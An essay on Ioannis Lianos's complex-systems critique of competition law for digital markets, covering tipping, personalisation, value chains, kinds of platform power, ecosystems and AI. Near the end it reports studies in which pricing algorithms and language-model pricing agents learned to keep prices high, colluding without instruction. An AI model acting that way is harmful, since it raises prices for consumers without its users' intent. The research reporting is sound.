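# Ioannis Lianos on Competition Law for Digital Markets as Complex Systems

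## What does Lianos say competition law misses in digital markets?

Competition law, called antitrust in the US, is the law against cartels, abuse of market power and harmful mergers. An authority investigating a dominant firm or a merger usually works in a fixed order. First it defines the relevant market, the set of products that buyers treat as substitutes. Authorities commonly test this by asking whether a single seller of all those products could profitably raise prices by a small, lasting amount, typically 5 to 10 per cent, or would lose too many buyers. The authority then assesses market power, a firm's ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing too many customers. It usually relies on market shares, concentration ratios and barriers to entry as evidence. Finally it looks for harm, which in practice means higher prices, lower output or worse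 quality. This procedure is based on neoclassical price theory, which explains how the choices of rational buyers and sellers bring a market to equilibrium through prices.

Ioannis Lianos thinks this routine fits digital markets badly. He is professor of global competition law and public policy at University College London, and was president of the Hellenic Competition Commission, Greece's competition authority, from August 2019 to January 2024. According to his European University Institute biography, *Ioannis Lianos*, he also headed the academic side of a competition-law project on the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) from 2014 to 2019 and has sat on the UK Competition Appeal Tribunal since 2024. He brought his argument to the Commission, which said in 2021 that it hoped new measurement tools would help the law escape "the narrow confines of price theory".

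Most of the argument dates from just before that appointment. *Polycentric Competition Law* (2018), an article in *Current Legal Problems*, names his alternative, a competition law that serves several social values and not only low prices and high output. *Digitalisation and Competition Law*, published in a Brazilian journal in May 2019, gives the fullest account of what has changed in digital markets. The short essay *Competition Law for a Complex Economy* (2019) supplies the vocabulary of complexity, and the long working paper *Competition Law for the Digital Era: A Complex Systems' Perspective* (August 2019) combines the two.

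Google, for example, handled more than 90 per cent of internet searches when Lianos wrote, but users pay nothing to search, so the price test has no price to start from. Lianos says the relevant market could be general search, search advertising, or comparison shopping, where Amazon becomes a rival. Google's share depends heavily on which of these an authority picks. Economists had already attacked market definition, and Louis Kaplow of Harvard proposed dropping it and measuring the gap between price and cost directly. Lianos goes further by objecting to the idea that power means power over price, which Kaplow's proposal keeps.

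### The complex economy

In *Competition Law for the Digital Era*, a set of slides from his time at the Greek competition authority, Lianos defines complex systems by quoting the economist Leigh Tesfatsion on "intricate systems of interdependent feedback loops" that connect individual behaviour with regularities in the whole. A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and strengthens or dampens the first change. The agents in such a system differ, affect one another's states, and keep learning and adapting. The system is also nonlinear, meaning that a small change in one input may produce a large change in behaviour.

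Lianos wants competition lawyers to adopt the terms that come from this. Increasing returns are advantages that grow with scale or use. The best-known example is the network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Tipping occurs when a small lead grows by itself until one firm holds most of the market. Path dependence means that the order of past events shapes the outcome, so two markets with identical buyers and products may end with different winners. He also lists leverage points, where a slight push moves the whole system.

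In Lianos's account, price theory describes a simpler world in which representative agents choose rationally, prices signal their preferences, and the analyst studies one well-defined market at a time. In the 2019 essay, he says this leaves out the dynamic complexity of the economy, the computational complexity of its agents and the connective complexity of their interactions. He barely explains these terms. Judging by the rest of the essay, dynamic complexity means that the economy keeps changing as its members respond to one another, so an authority's analysis of equilibrium may already be out of date when it is made. Computational complexity refers to the mixture of people and organisations in the economy, which have very different ways of working out what to do. By connective complexity he seems to mean that roles and ties cross market boundaries. For example, a person on a platform may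 be both a consumer and a producer, while that person's data serve as raw material.

Lianos still makes this criticism, though in more sociological terms. In *Minding Competition in Complex Adaptive Social Systems*, Lianos (2024) objects to an "asocial and abstract conception of markets" and to a narrow notion of market power. Lianos and Milliou (2026) call consumer welfare, the standard he criticizes, the dominant one so far in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Competition Policy Standards*, a note they drafted for a 2023 OECD meeting.

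Lianos's criticism applies more to routine enforcement than to economics as a discipline, since economists had already developed many of the relevant ideas. In his footnotes, he cites Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, mainstream economists who analysed network effects and competition between whole systems of products in 1994. He also credits the literature on multi-sided platforms, which serve several groups of customers that attract one another, with correctly explaining how a platform subsidises one group and charges another.

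### Tipping, worked through

Tipping is a useful test of how much of complexity price theory can absorb, because the classic model of it is simple. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur showed that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the efficient one, that nobody could have predicted from supply and demand, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies cannot easily dislodge. The illustrative example below applies his model to two platforms. Neither the platforms nor the numbers come from Lianos.

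Half the users value platform A at 10 and platform B at 8. The other half have the reverse taste. Each existing user adds 0.01 to a platform's value for the next arrival. Users arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever platform is worth more to them at that moment, and stay there. With *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> for the number of users each platform already has, the values are:

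| | Platform A | Platform B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User who prefers A | 10 + 0.01 *n*<sub>A</sub> | 8 + 0.01 *n*<sub>B</sub> |
| User who prefers B | 8 + 0.01 *n*<sub>A</sub> | 10 + 0.01 *n*<sub>B</sub> |

At first everyone follows their own taste, and A's lead rises and falls at random. A user who prefers B will still join A once 8 + 0.01 *n*<sub>A</sub> exceeds 10 + 0.01 *n*<sub>B</sub>, which happens when A leads by more than (10 − 8) / 0.01, or 200 users. From then on every newcomer joins A and widens the lead. Likewise, every newcomer joins B once B leads by more than 200 users. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the general formula for the threshold.

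One platform eventually crosses its threshold, on average after about 40,000 arrivals. If A crosses, it then has roughly 20,100 users to B's 19,900, a split of 50.25 to 49.75. An authority that measured market shares that day would find two evenly matched rivals, although the contest for new users was over. The authority would also have little time to intervene. A subsidy that made B worth 0.50 more to every newcomer would raise A's threshold from 200 to 250. This would reopen the contest if the subsidy came within about fifty arrivals after A crossed 200, but a later subsidy would change nobody's choice.

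This is a difficulty for a method that starts from market shares, but it does not refute price theory. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the working paper behind the later article, Arthur (1983) assumes rational and fully informed agents and describes the set-up as neoclassical. He also says that a market may not tip if the gains from wider use run out, in which case two technologies can share it. His basic model leaves out strategic pricing because nobody in it owns the technologies, whereas platforms have owners who can spend money to gain or regain a lead.

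The Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns* gives Facebook's win over Myspace, perhaps partly by chance, as an example of tipping, where one firm comes to dominate a market. In his slides, Lianos asks whether network and learning effects always produce such a winner, and lists Betamax, BlackBerry, Symbian and Windows Phone alongside the successes. His case for a new kind of competition law needs more than tipping, and he looks for the rest in three trends, which he calls futurity, personalisation and cybernetics.

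### Futurity

The word comes from John R. Commons, an American institutional economist, who used it for the reorientation of economies towards the future. Investors value a business as a going concern, by the profits they expect from it. Lianos says investors in digital markets seek "pots of gold" far in the future, which they expect to find at bottlenecks such as operating systems, search engines, app stores and the cloud.

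That expectation changes how firms compete. A platform may give its product away or sell it below cost, gather users, buy potential rivals and lose money for years, because shareholders reward the position it is building. Its market value rises long before anyone pays a monopoly price, so an authority that looks for the power to raise prices in an existing market is looking too late.

Much of this is ordinary finance. Every share price rests on expected profits, and the forecast that one platform will take most of a market comes from network economics. Merger control already looks ahead, and Lianos treats competition law's recent interest in innovation as a sign of futurity. The complexity comes from a feedback loop between valuation and the market. A high share price makes capital cheap, and that capital funds free products and acquisitions, which bring in the users who justify the share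 price. Arthur had noticed a similar effect among competing standards, where a belief that one standard will prevail can help it do so, even if there is little basis for the belief.

Lianos describes the parts of this loop but does not estimate its strength, and some of his evidence is weak. For example, he notes on one slide that Google's stock rose after the European Commission fined the company over AdSense, its advertising service, but investors may have expected a harsher penalty.

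Part of Lianos's argument is political. He objects that "superstar" platforms make enormous profits without investing them productively, and he wants competition law to consider who receives the gains from digital innovation. This is why he is interested in vertical competition, the struggle between firms at different stages of production over those gains. Readers may share this aim, but it doesn't follow from any theorem about feedback loops.

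Lianos's main example of futurity was the initial coin offering (ICO), in which a start-up raises money by selling its own digital tokens, often based on a "white paper" about a product that does not exist yet. He wrote in May 2019 that ICOs had become the main source of funding for projects built on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. He quoted Lana Swartz's observation that people treat a proposed blockchain project as if it already existed.

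By then the boom had collapsed. Howell, Niessner and Yermack cite an estimate that ICOs raised over $31 billion between January 2016 and August 2019, with explosive growth in 2017 and early 2018. But as early as February 2018, Morris (2018) reported in *Fortune* that 46 per cent of 902 offerings from the previous year had failed, 142 of them before raising any funds and 276 afterwards. In the second quarter of 2018, 55 per cent of offerings missed their funding goals, according to figures in the Cayman Compass. EY (2018) found that 86 per cent of the leading tokens listed on an exchange in 2017 were below their listing price, and about 30 per cent had lost almost all their value.

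The ICO still shows people paying for an expected future, but it has become a poor example of future market power because most buyers acquired a stake in nothing of value. Investors can be collectively wrong about where the bottlenecks will be, so a high valuation is not a reliable warning of future dominance. EY's sample gives Lianos some support, since ten tokens accounted for essentially all the gains, and most of those were in blockchain infrastructure.

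Initial coin offerings (ICOs) may return in a tamer form. Vigna (2026), in *Is the SEC creating a better version of the ICO?*, remembers the ICO boom as "a manic free-for-all" that contained the germ of a good idea. In August 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed two exemptions from registration for token sales, one for up to $5 million over four years and one for up to $75 million, according to WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026). Five securities-law scholars called the plan fundamentally flawed in the public consultation, which closed on 20 October, according to FintecDaily's *SEC 的 Crypto 新规公示期结束，离「合规 ICO」还有多远？* (2026).

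### Personalisation

Firms collect data on what people do and use predictive software to infer each customer's preferences. They can then cheaply customise products for that person. The customer saves time by leaving the choice to whichever firm knows them best, and that firm learns still more. At some point, Lianos argues, no rival has enough data to match the offer, and that individual's "personalised market" tips in the firm's favour. The firm can then decide which other firms reach the customer, and on what terms.

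Health care is his main example. A company might combine drugs with sensors, medical records, and genetic and lifestyle data, and adjust the treatment as results come in. Drug makers have built their business on patents and getting medicines approved. If data become the starting point, digital intermediaries with better algorithms could move to the centre of the industry, and a patient who depends on one provider's records would find it hard to leave.

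Lianos is inconsistent about how certain tipping is. In the short essay, he writes that personalised markets "may" tip. In the introduction to the May study, he writes that they "will likely" tip, and further on that they "will", though he then allows that preferences evolve and some competition may survive. The weaker wording is safer. His mechanism also differs from Arthur's, in which a user gains because other people have joined. Here the advantage comes largely from one person's own history with one firm. Economists have long called this a switching cost, and an obvious remedy is data portability, the right to take one's records elsewhere. There would be increasing returns if the firm learned across customers, so that each new patient's data improved the predictions for all the others.

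Whether such learning continues or levels off is an empirical question that matters a great deal by Arthur's reasoning, but Lianos offers no measurements. In a footnote he acknowledges scholars who deny that large data holdings create a serious barrier to entry, because data are easy to collect and several firms can use the same data at once. He answers that they disregard many potential barriers and rely on a limited set of studies, often of a single market. His reply is fair, but it does little to shift the burden of proof.

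Lianos also has worries about personalisation that have little to do with tipping. Users must accept a platform's privacy terms or go without the service, and a firm with privileged access to people's attention might turn its economic power into political or cultural power. These claims are about autonomy and democracy, and they don't depend on the economy being a complex system.

### Cybernetics

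The third trend, which Lianos calls arguably the most important, is a shift from markets that discover what people want to platforms that predict it. He calls this shift cybernetics, after the study of control through feedback. In the usual account of markets, prices give producers condensed information about preferences. Umbrella makers can respond to a higher price by making more umbrellas, without knowing why people want them.

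A platform with detailed records of what people look at and buy can learn to predict their preferences without waiting for choices in a decentralised market to reveal them. Its recommendations improve with use. It can also charge different groups different prices, subsidising some at the expense of others, or set a price for each person. Outsiders can learn less about demand from prices that vary in this way. The platform also decides which options people see and in what order, and Lianos suspects that users may trust a machine's advice more than a person's. The platform can therefore steer choices as well as predict them. Because it sets rules for sellers and also manages demand, he compares it to a private version of a "centrally-planned mini-economy".

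The pricing argument is established economics. Economists have long studied price discrimination, and the theory of multi-sided platforms explains why one group pays nothing while another pays a lot. The comparison to a planner is a political argument that someone ought to hold such a planner to account. In 2019 Lianos suggested blockchain as a possible way out, because its shared ledger would give every participant the information that a platform keeps to itself, but he also asked whether this was more than a "dream".

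The strongest complexity argument in the papers concerns the feedback loop between recommendations and preferences. A recommendation influences what a person buys, the purchase becomes training data, and the retrained system makes the next recommendation, so the loop partly shapes the person's preferences. Standard price theory takes preferences as given, and so does an authority that infers from people's choices which products are substitutes. If a platform's ranking has shaped those choices, the evidence used to define the relevant market comes partly from the firm under investigation.

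Lianos does not say how large the effect is. Prices still play a role in digital markets, where advertisers bid for places beside search results and marketplace sellers watch one another's prices closely. Someone who follows a good recommendation has not necessarily been manipulated. To tell a good recommendation from manipulation, an authority would have to see what the same people buy when the platform changes its ranking, and usually only the platform can run that experiment.

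## What would Lianos have authorities examine instead?

Authorities usually compare firms that sell similar products. Lianos wants them to also examine how firms that depend on one another divide the money. Such firms form a value chain, the sequence of activities, often carried out by different firms, that turns inputs into a product sold to a user. For a phone app, a developer writes the app, a cloud company hosts it, an app store distributes it and a payment firm collects the price. These firms mostly don't compete for the same customers, but each wants a larger share of what the user pays. Lianos calls this struggle vertical competition.

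### Dividing six euros

Suppose an app sells for €10 and costs €4 to provide, and the app store takes €3 of the remaining €6. That fee matches the 30 per cent commission that Apple charged developers, according to ProMarket (2021). The store then raises its fee to €4. The developer leaves the price at €10, perhaps because similar apps cost the same, and keeps €2 instead of €3. Users pay the same as before, so an authority that examined only consumer prices would find nothing wrong.

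A price theorist would answer that the developer may invest less. If the next version of the app would cost €2.50 per copy to develop, it is worth building when each copy brings in €3 but not when it brings in €2. Users then miss out on a better app, which is an ordinary harm to consumers. Lianos and Milliou accept this point, and explain that the consumer welfare standard, correctly applied, covers harm to trading partners if it later affects the price, quality or variety of what consumers can buy.

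The fee is also the price the developer pays the store for distribution, and it has risen by a third. Lianos and Milliou note that EU guidelines count businesses that use a product as an input among its consumers, so an authority that defined a market for app distribution could find the increase without any new theory.

The real disagreement is over a fee rise that only moves money from a developer to the firm charging the fee. If the developer would have built the next version anyway, users lose nothing. Price theorists usually leave such transfers to taxes and social policy. In *Value extraction and institutions in digital capitalism*, Lianos (2023) calls this the "separability thesis" and objects that it pushes questions of power aside. In the May 2019 study, Lianos had also made the practical objection that the tax system has only a limited ability to deal with the social costs of digital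 change. But a competition authority wouldn't necessarily do better, because it deals with one dispute at a time and knows little about the incomes of the people behind the two firms.

Lianos also makes an efficiency argument. He complains that "superstar" platforms don't invest their profits productively, and in *Mind The (Institutional) Gap*, Lianos (2022) adds that the partners they squeeze may lose both the means and the incentive to do research. His slides from the Greek authority chart buybacks, dividends and research spending at Apple and Microsoft from 2016 to 2018, but the charts are not evidence of what developers would have done with the money.

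### The value chain approach

In a value chain analysis, the authority maps every stage, works out what each firm contributes and what it keeps, and looks for the reasons. Lianos writes that a firm may keep a large share because it faces little competition at its own stage, because it controls something the others cannot do without, or because it decides how the whole chain is organised. Competition authorities already look for the first two, but the third is less familiar.

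The map has to cover the whole chain because, as Lianos observed in May 2019, each firm wants a monopoly at its own stage and competition at every other. An app store gains when thousands of developers undercut one another. A firm that cannot weaken another stage may instead cooperate with the monopolist there and share the profits. Google and Apple, for example, compete in phones, but Google has paid Apple billions of dollars a year for search traffic.

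An authority that intervenes at one stage may therefore just move the money to another. If it capped the store's fee at €3 and a payment firm without rivals then charged €1 more, the developer would be no better off. In the long working paper of 2019, Lianos noted that authorities had used value chains in sector inquiries but not in deciding cases. He proposed using them to supplement market definition, and did not yet suggest dropping market definition.

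### Seven kinds of power

Lianos needs a broader idea of power than power over price to explain why one firm keeps more than another. He developed it with the economist Bruno Carballa-Smichowski, and *A Coat of Many Colours* (Lianos and Carballa-Smichowski, 2022) is their main statement of it. An early version of their table of kinds of power listed six. *Ecosystem Competition* (Lianos, 2026), a set of slides for a February 2026 talk in Washington, adds coercion.

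The table below paraphrases that version. The platform examples for bottlenecks, unequal dependence and panopticon power draw on Lianos (2021), in *Computational Competition Law and Economics*, a report he directed at the Greek authority. The example of architectural power comes from ProMarket, and the other examples are illustrations.

| Kind of power | Source | How a firm exerts it | Platform example | Metric or model, according to Lianos in 2026 |
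| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coercion | Ability to influence others' conduct directly in bargaining | Leaves them no reasonable alternative | A delivery app tells couriers to accept lower pay or leave | No |
| Credible sanctions | Ability to punish | Threatens another firm's gains | A marketplace demotes sellers who charge less on their own websites | Yes |
| Standard market power | Market structure | Changes prices or quantities | A search engine with few rivals charges advertisers more | Yes |
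| Bottleneck | An essential input, or users who cannot easily switch | Shuts others out | Google ties its search app to its Play Store | Yes |
| Unequal dependence | One partner needs the other more | Bargains for a larger share of the joint value | Tinder accepts Apple's terms | No |
| Panopticon | A network position that gives access to valuable information | Uses the information to gain a larger share | Amazon records what shoppers look for and cannot find | No |
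| Architectural | Ability to shape an industry's technology, institutions or social ties | Organises the industry to gain a larger share | Apple changes what apps may do on its phones | No |

Tinder is a good example of unequal dependence because it needs Apple more than Apple needs it, even though Tinder is a large company. Apple's customers are unlikely to carry a second phone, and they can easily find another dating app. If Tinder lost all the iPhone owners, it would also become less attractive to everyone else.

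Lianos takes the idea of panopticon power from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how states exploit the hubs of global networks. The name refers to Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. A hub gains this power from the information that passes through it, even if no one depends on it. Firms may pass information through a hub voluntarily because it is convenient, or because they trust the hub more than one another. The hub can also learn about firms it has no dealings with.

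The categories can overlap, since an app store that raises its fee may control a bottleneck, have developers who depend on it, threaten to remove those developers, and write the technical rules. An authority would still need to identify the source of the power, because the remedies differ. A rival store might remove a bottleneck, while a ban on using sellers' data would address panopticon power.

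### Measuring power

In his short 2019 essay, Lianos admitted that "we crucially lack the operational concepts, tools and metrics" to take his programme further. In February 2026, he still wrote "No" in the metrics column for four of the seven kinds of power, including panopticon and architectural power, the two he calls positional.

The "No" needs qualifying somewhat, because Lianos and Carballa-Smichowski had already proposed measures of unequal dependence and panopticon power in 2022. Lianos headed the column "standard metrics or modelling" in the older table, so he probably still means that no measure has become standard.

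The measure of dependence comes from network analysis. In the 2021 report, Lianos represents each firm as a point and each sale as an arrow from seller to buyer. A firm's betweenness centrality, *BC*, is the share of all paths through the chain that pass through that firm. Its power is its share of the squared centralities:

power of firm *x* = *BC*<sub>x</sub>² / (sum of *BC*² for all firms in the chain)

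The report compares two chains, each with a single retailer. In the first, the retailer buys from two suppliers. Every path passes through the retailer and half pass through each supplier, so the retailer scores 1 / (1 + 0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.67. In the second, the retailer buys from four suppliers, each with a centrality of 0.25, and scores 1 / (1 + 4 × 0.25²), or 0.80. The second retailer has more power over its suppliers because each one matters less.

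But the difference between the two retailers' scores comes entirely from the squaring. Without it, both would score 0.5, because the suppliers' centralities add up to 1 in either chain. The formula also gives the same score whether four suppliers are interchangeable or each makes an indispensable part. A lone app store with a thousand equal developers would score 0.999 whether its fee was €3 or €4. The score describes a firm's position, so an authority would still have to show that firms in such positions keep more of the money. Lianos and Carballa-Smichowski tested their measure of dependence and concluded that it could reduce both mistaken findings of dominance and failures to find it.

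To measure panopticon power, Lianos adapts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the usual measure of concentration, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. He replaces market shares with shares of valuable data, weighted by volume and quality. If one of two retailers holds 60 per cent of the data by volume and 80 per cent by quality, equal weights give it a 70 per cent share, and the index is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. The index falls to 0.52 if only volume counts and rises to 0.68 if only quality counts. The analyst has to choose the weights and score the quality. The index also leaves out how easily a firm can combine the data with other data, although Lianos says this can be very important in mergers such as Apple's purchase of the music-recognition service Shazam.

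That leaves coercion and architectural power without a measure. Courts often decide cases without numbers, so this does not make the typology unusable. But architectural power is its most distinctive part, and a firm cannot easily tell in advance how much of that power it could have before the law applied.

In his 2024 study, Lianos considers how sociology can contribute to new metrics of power and takes up two ideas from social network analysis, structural holes and weak ties. A structural hole is a gap between groups that have no direct dealings, and anyone who bridges it can profit from controlling what passes across. An app store, for example, bridges the gap between developers and millions of users. Weak ties are loose acquaintances, who often bring news that close contacts don't have. Both ideas help explain why a position in a network can be valuable, but setting a legal threshold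 for it is harder. Lianos also concedes in the study that "no serious alternative systematic framework" to neoclassical economics has yet emerged.

### Competition in ecosystems

Some digital businesses form ecosystems, which are too complex to describe as a chain. An ecosystem is a group of firms, usually organised by one of them, whose products are worth more together. For example, a games console and its games have little or no value without each other. Economists call the firms that make the additional products, in this case the games, complementors.

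Jacobides and Lianos (2021), in *Ecosystems and competition law in theory and practice*, argued that competition now takes place in ecosystems rather than in the relevant product market. Michael Jacobides is a business strategy scholar who has advised digital companies and competition authorities. In their summary for ProMarket, the two distinguish an ecosystem of products, such as Apple's phones, computers and services, from an ecosystem of firms, such as the developers around its app store. Apple has both, and they reinforce each other. Customers who own several Apple products are reluctant to leave, so developers have to go through Apple to reach them.

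In his 2026 slides, partly inspired by a presentation of Carballa-Smichowski's, Lianos separates three levels of competition and illustrates them with game consoles:

- PlayStation competes with Xbox, ecosystem against ecosystem.
- Inside PlayStation, studios with similar games compete for the same players.
- Sony, which runs PlayStation, competes with the studios over the value they create together, although a console is no substitute for a game. A studio may also become a rival to Sony later.

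Ordinary market analysis works for rival consoles and rival games, because in both cases buyers choose between substitutes. It works less well for Sony and its studios, which are in the same position as the app store and the developer.

To show what market shares leave out, Jacobides and Lianos imagine in ProMarket a world economy of just three firms, Apple, Google and Amazon, each offering every kind of good. They say traditional metrics "would find no fault". This is an exaggeration, because three equal firms would score about 3,300 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. But a one-third share is normally too small to make a firm dominant, so the three might indeed escape the law on abuse of dominance. Jacobides and Lianos wanted a theory of "ecosystem failure" to match economists' theory of market failure, and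 acknowledged that nobody had one yet.

Lianos has moved further from market definition over time. In the 2021 report, Lianos still thought market definition adequate for some connected products. If a manufacturer sells printers cheaply and ink at a high price, the same people buy both, so an authority can add up the effects on them. Search is harder because users and advertisers are different groups, and the authority must choose between them or balance one against the other. Ecosystems of many independent firms are harder still. By 2026, Lianos's answer to whether an authority needs to define markets was "Not necessary", because it can examine power and anticompetitive effects directly.

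Market definition may be difficult to avoid altogether. The 2021 report suggested a safe harbour for a leading firm whose complementors could turn to at least four other independent ecosystems at a comparable cost. To count those ecosystems, an authority has to decide which ones a complementor would accept as substitutes, which is market definition from the complementor's side.

Fair shares raise a similar problem. Lianos, Eller and Kleinschmitt (2026), in *Towards a Legal Theory of Digital Ecosystems*, warn that leading firms may capture a disproportionate part of the value from joint innovation if ecosystems rely only on private rules. But an authority cannot tell from the network scores whether €3 out of €6 is too much. It needs a benchmark. One option is the fee that the store would charge if it faced effective competition, which the authority would need price theory to work out. The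 other is a benchmark based on the values of the society concerned.

### Several values, several laws

Lianos chose the second course in *Polycentric Competition Law*. Lianos and Milliou explain the reasoning by distinguishing consumers from citizens. The same person may download a free app that collects personal data and vote for a strict privacy law. An economist who infers preferences from purchases counts only the download. Lianos and Milliou see no reason to ignore the vote, or the constitution people live under. A polycentric authority could therefore consider inequality, the environment and the interests of future generations, including some benefits outside the relevant market.

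One objection is that pursuing many goals leaves judges without a rule for weighing them. Suppose the app store spends its extra euro on checking apps for spyware. Users gain privacy, developers lose income, and a judge who cares about both could decide either way. Firms could not predict the result, and the judge could justify almost any decision afterwards.

Lianos replies that judges are not free to choose the values. He and Milliou would have them look to constitutions, treaties and sector legislation. The EU treaty, for instance, calls for a "highly competitive social market economy" that aims at full employment and social progress. They add that the consumer welfare standard also trades some people's gains against other people's losses, and that enforcers rarely try to measure actual changes in consumer welfare.

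The reply explains where the values come from but doesn't rank them. The treaty lists competitiveness and social progress together without saying which should prevail in a dispute over an app. Lianos has suggested giving priority to the worse off, but that rule is awkward in platform cases, where the developer may be a rich games company and the buyer a student. Lianos and Milliou concede that the practical implications of the polycentric approach are "yet however to be determined". They suggest agent-based modelling, in which a computer simulates many different firms and people who learn and respond to one another. Such a model could estimate who would gain and lose from a decision, but judges would still have to decide whose gain mattered more.

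While Lianos was its president, the Greek authority accepted that broader social and economic rights could sometimes affect how it interprets effective competition. The case Lianos and Milliou describe is a 2021 decision that fined a waste-oil company €111,600, which is very different from a dispute with Apple or Google.

Lianos favours a "toolkit" that combines several fields of law, so competition law would not have to protect all these values alone. Each country would choose its own mix according to what its institutions can do. In earlier slides, Lianos lists options including codes of conduct, data portability, collective bargaining and regulation like that of public utilities, though he asks there whether platforms are natural monopolies. In the app example, developers might bargain with the store as a group, or a regulator might require the store to let them advertise cheaper offers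 elsewhere. By 2022, Lianos saw such a toolkit forming in the EU, which had added laws on platforms and data to its competition and privacy rules and was still debating a law on AI.

Lianos draws his theoretical reason for wanting so many instruments from complexity science. In the 2021 report, he argues that a regulatory system must be at least as complex as the behaviour it regulates. This principle makes sense for a controller that must respond differently to every disturbance, but law doesn't always work that way. A short ban on price-fixing covers countless schemes, including ones nobody had thought of when legislators wrote it. Adding laws also creates more potential conflicts between them, and Lianos found the interplay of the new EU rules "not yet easy to fully comprehend".

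## What does the approach imply for AI markets?

Lianos's argument already included AI in 2019, mostly as something that would strengthen tipping. In the May study, he noted that a search engine's results improve as more people use it, which makes it more attractive to users and advertisers. His idea of cybernetics also included digital assistants that would learn from each purchase, largely without human help. Oxford Law Blogs' *The Rise of the Machines* (2016) had already warned that such a "personal digital butler" could reduce competition and leave its owner poorer.

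In *Synthetic futures and competition law*, Lianos (2025) argues that competition authorities should rely more on the precautionary principle, the rule that serious threats may justify action before scientists have established the harm. He thinks the principle already describes how they behave, since they began warning about AI before they had firm evidence.

Lianos attributes four features to AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology. Asymmetry means a few actors may gain more power than states can contain. Hyper-evolution is the rapid spread of technologies whose advantages of scale and learning favour a few firms. Omni-use means one technology serves many industries, so changes in one market feed back into others. Autonomy means systems act without human direction, which makes their effects hard to forecast. Autonomy has the weakest precedent of the four, since railways also concentrated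 power and electricity also served every industry.

### Why expected costs and benefits may mislead

Competition authorities normally compare the expected costs and benefits of intervening. Suppose a cloud company wants exclusive rights to sell access to a developer's AI models. The deal would certainly save customers €100 million, but it might also end competition in that market, at a cost of €5 billion. The authority should allow the deal if the chance of that is 1 per cent, because the expected loss is €50 million, but block it if the chance is 3 per cent, because the expected loss is then €150 million. If nobody can tell whether the chance is 1 or 3 per cent, the authority can't use this method to decide.

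Lianos calls this situation uncertainty, as opposed to risk, where analysts know the probabilities. In a state of ignorance, they can't even list the possible outcomes. He thinks authorities dealing with complex systems often face uncertainty or ignorance, because the systems' parts keep adapting. Such systems also shift abruptly and sometimes irreversibly. Their harms have "fat tails", meaning that extreme losses are more common than the typical case suggests.

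The usual method can account for irreversibility and extreme losses. The authority in the example has already put a figure on the extreme loss, and it could add a value for keeping its options open, as Lianos mentions. Missing probabilities are a deeper problem. Bayesian statisticians would have the authority start from its best guess and revise it as evidence arrives, but Lianos objects that the initial guess may affect the conclusion. However, a precautionary authority must also guess which threats are plausible enough to act on.

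Lianos sets aside AI's possible effects on democracy, workers' share of income, the environment and human survival, so the very large harms in his argument must be harms to competition. He doesn't estimate how large those could be.

### Collusion by pricing algorithms

Lianos borrows a classification of threats from the economist Alan Randall and places algorithmic collusion among the new threats that authorities can foresee and prevent. Firms can use algorithms to carry out a price-fixing agreement that people made, or rivals can use the same supplier's pricing software. Algorithms that learn to keep prices high without any human agreement are harder for the law to address.

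In a 2015 theoretical model, Bruno Salcedo found that every long-run equilibrium led to monopoly or collusive profits, but only under demanding conditions. Firms had to set prices through algorithms that respond to the market, keep those algorithms fixed in the short run, revise them later, and be able to decode their rivals' algorithms.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues ran experiments instead. They placed algorithms in a standard economic model in which a few sellers set prices over and over again. The algorithms used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Such an algorithm keeps a score for every price it could charge in every situation, and after each round it updates the score of the price it chose:

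new score = old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score available next round − old score)

Here α sets how fast the algorithm learns and δ sets how much later profits count. A price cut may bring a high profit now but lead to a situation with low scores, so the algorithm can learn to avoid such cuts. According to Lianos, the algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they did not communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude. But Timo Klein noted that many results of this kind did not hold when the profits changed slightly, or did not seem to reflect an equilibrium.

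High prices last only if a seller loses by undercutting, which is more likely when rivals react quickly. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €5,000 a week at a high price. A station that undercuts earns €8,000 a week until its rival responds, and €2,000 a week afterwards. Over ten weeks, keeping the price high earns €50,000, while undercutting earns €26,000 if the rival responds after one week and €56,000 if it takes six.

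Assad and colleagues studied petrol stations in Germany. They concluded that widespread algorithmic pricing could facilitate collusion, because it made price cuts easier to detect and punish, whatever type of learning algorithm the stations used.

Pricing agents built on large language models may need even less direction. In later simulations that Lianos reports, such models learned from experience to set profitable prices without explicit instructions. The researchers thought it "conceivable" that these agents would collude even if their users did not intend it and wrote nothing suspicious in their instructions. An authority that looked for intent might find none. An OECD note, *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (Thiemann, 2025), lists liability among the questions that need more research.

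The experiments show that algorithms can learn to collude, and the German study is the best evidence that pricing software has this effect in practice. Neither shows how common it is. In 2020 Thibault Schrepel called algorithmic collusion "a fundamentally unimportant subject" for competition law because he saw little evidence and few cases. That now seems too dismissive, but a prominent case since then involves rivals pooling private data through one supplier, a problem that long predates learning algorithms. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage over software that used landlords' private data to help them raise rents.

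### Exploitation and exclusion

Lianos lists the exploitation of users among the threats that become apparent only once a technology is widespread. One of his examples is personalised pricing. Suppose three buyers value a game at €12, €10 and €7, and each copy costs €4 to supply. A seller that has to charge everyone the same price makes the most profit by selling two copies at €10. The first buyer then pays €2 less than the game is worth to them. If the seller can predict what each person would pay, it charges €12, €10 and €7. The third buyer now gets the game, but all three pay the full amount it is worth to them.

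Real predictions are less exact, and Lianos accepts that the overall effect on welfare is ambiguous. He also worries about large-scale manipulation and about developers who claim rights over what users upload or generate. He says the authorities' reports have overlooked the cumulative effect of AI spreading through many activities at once.

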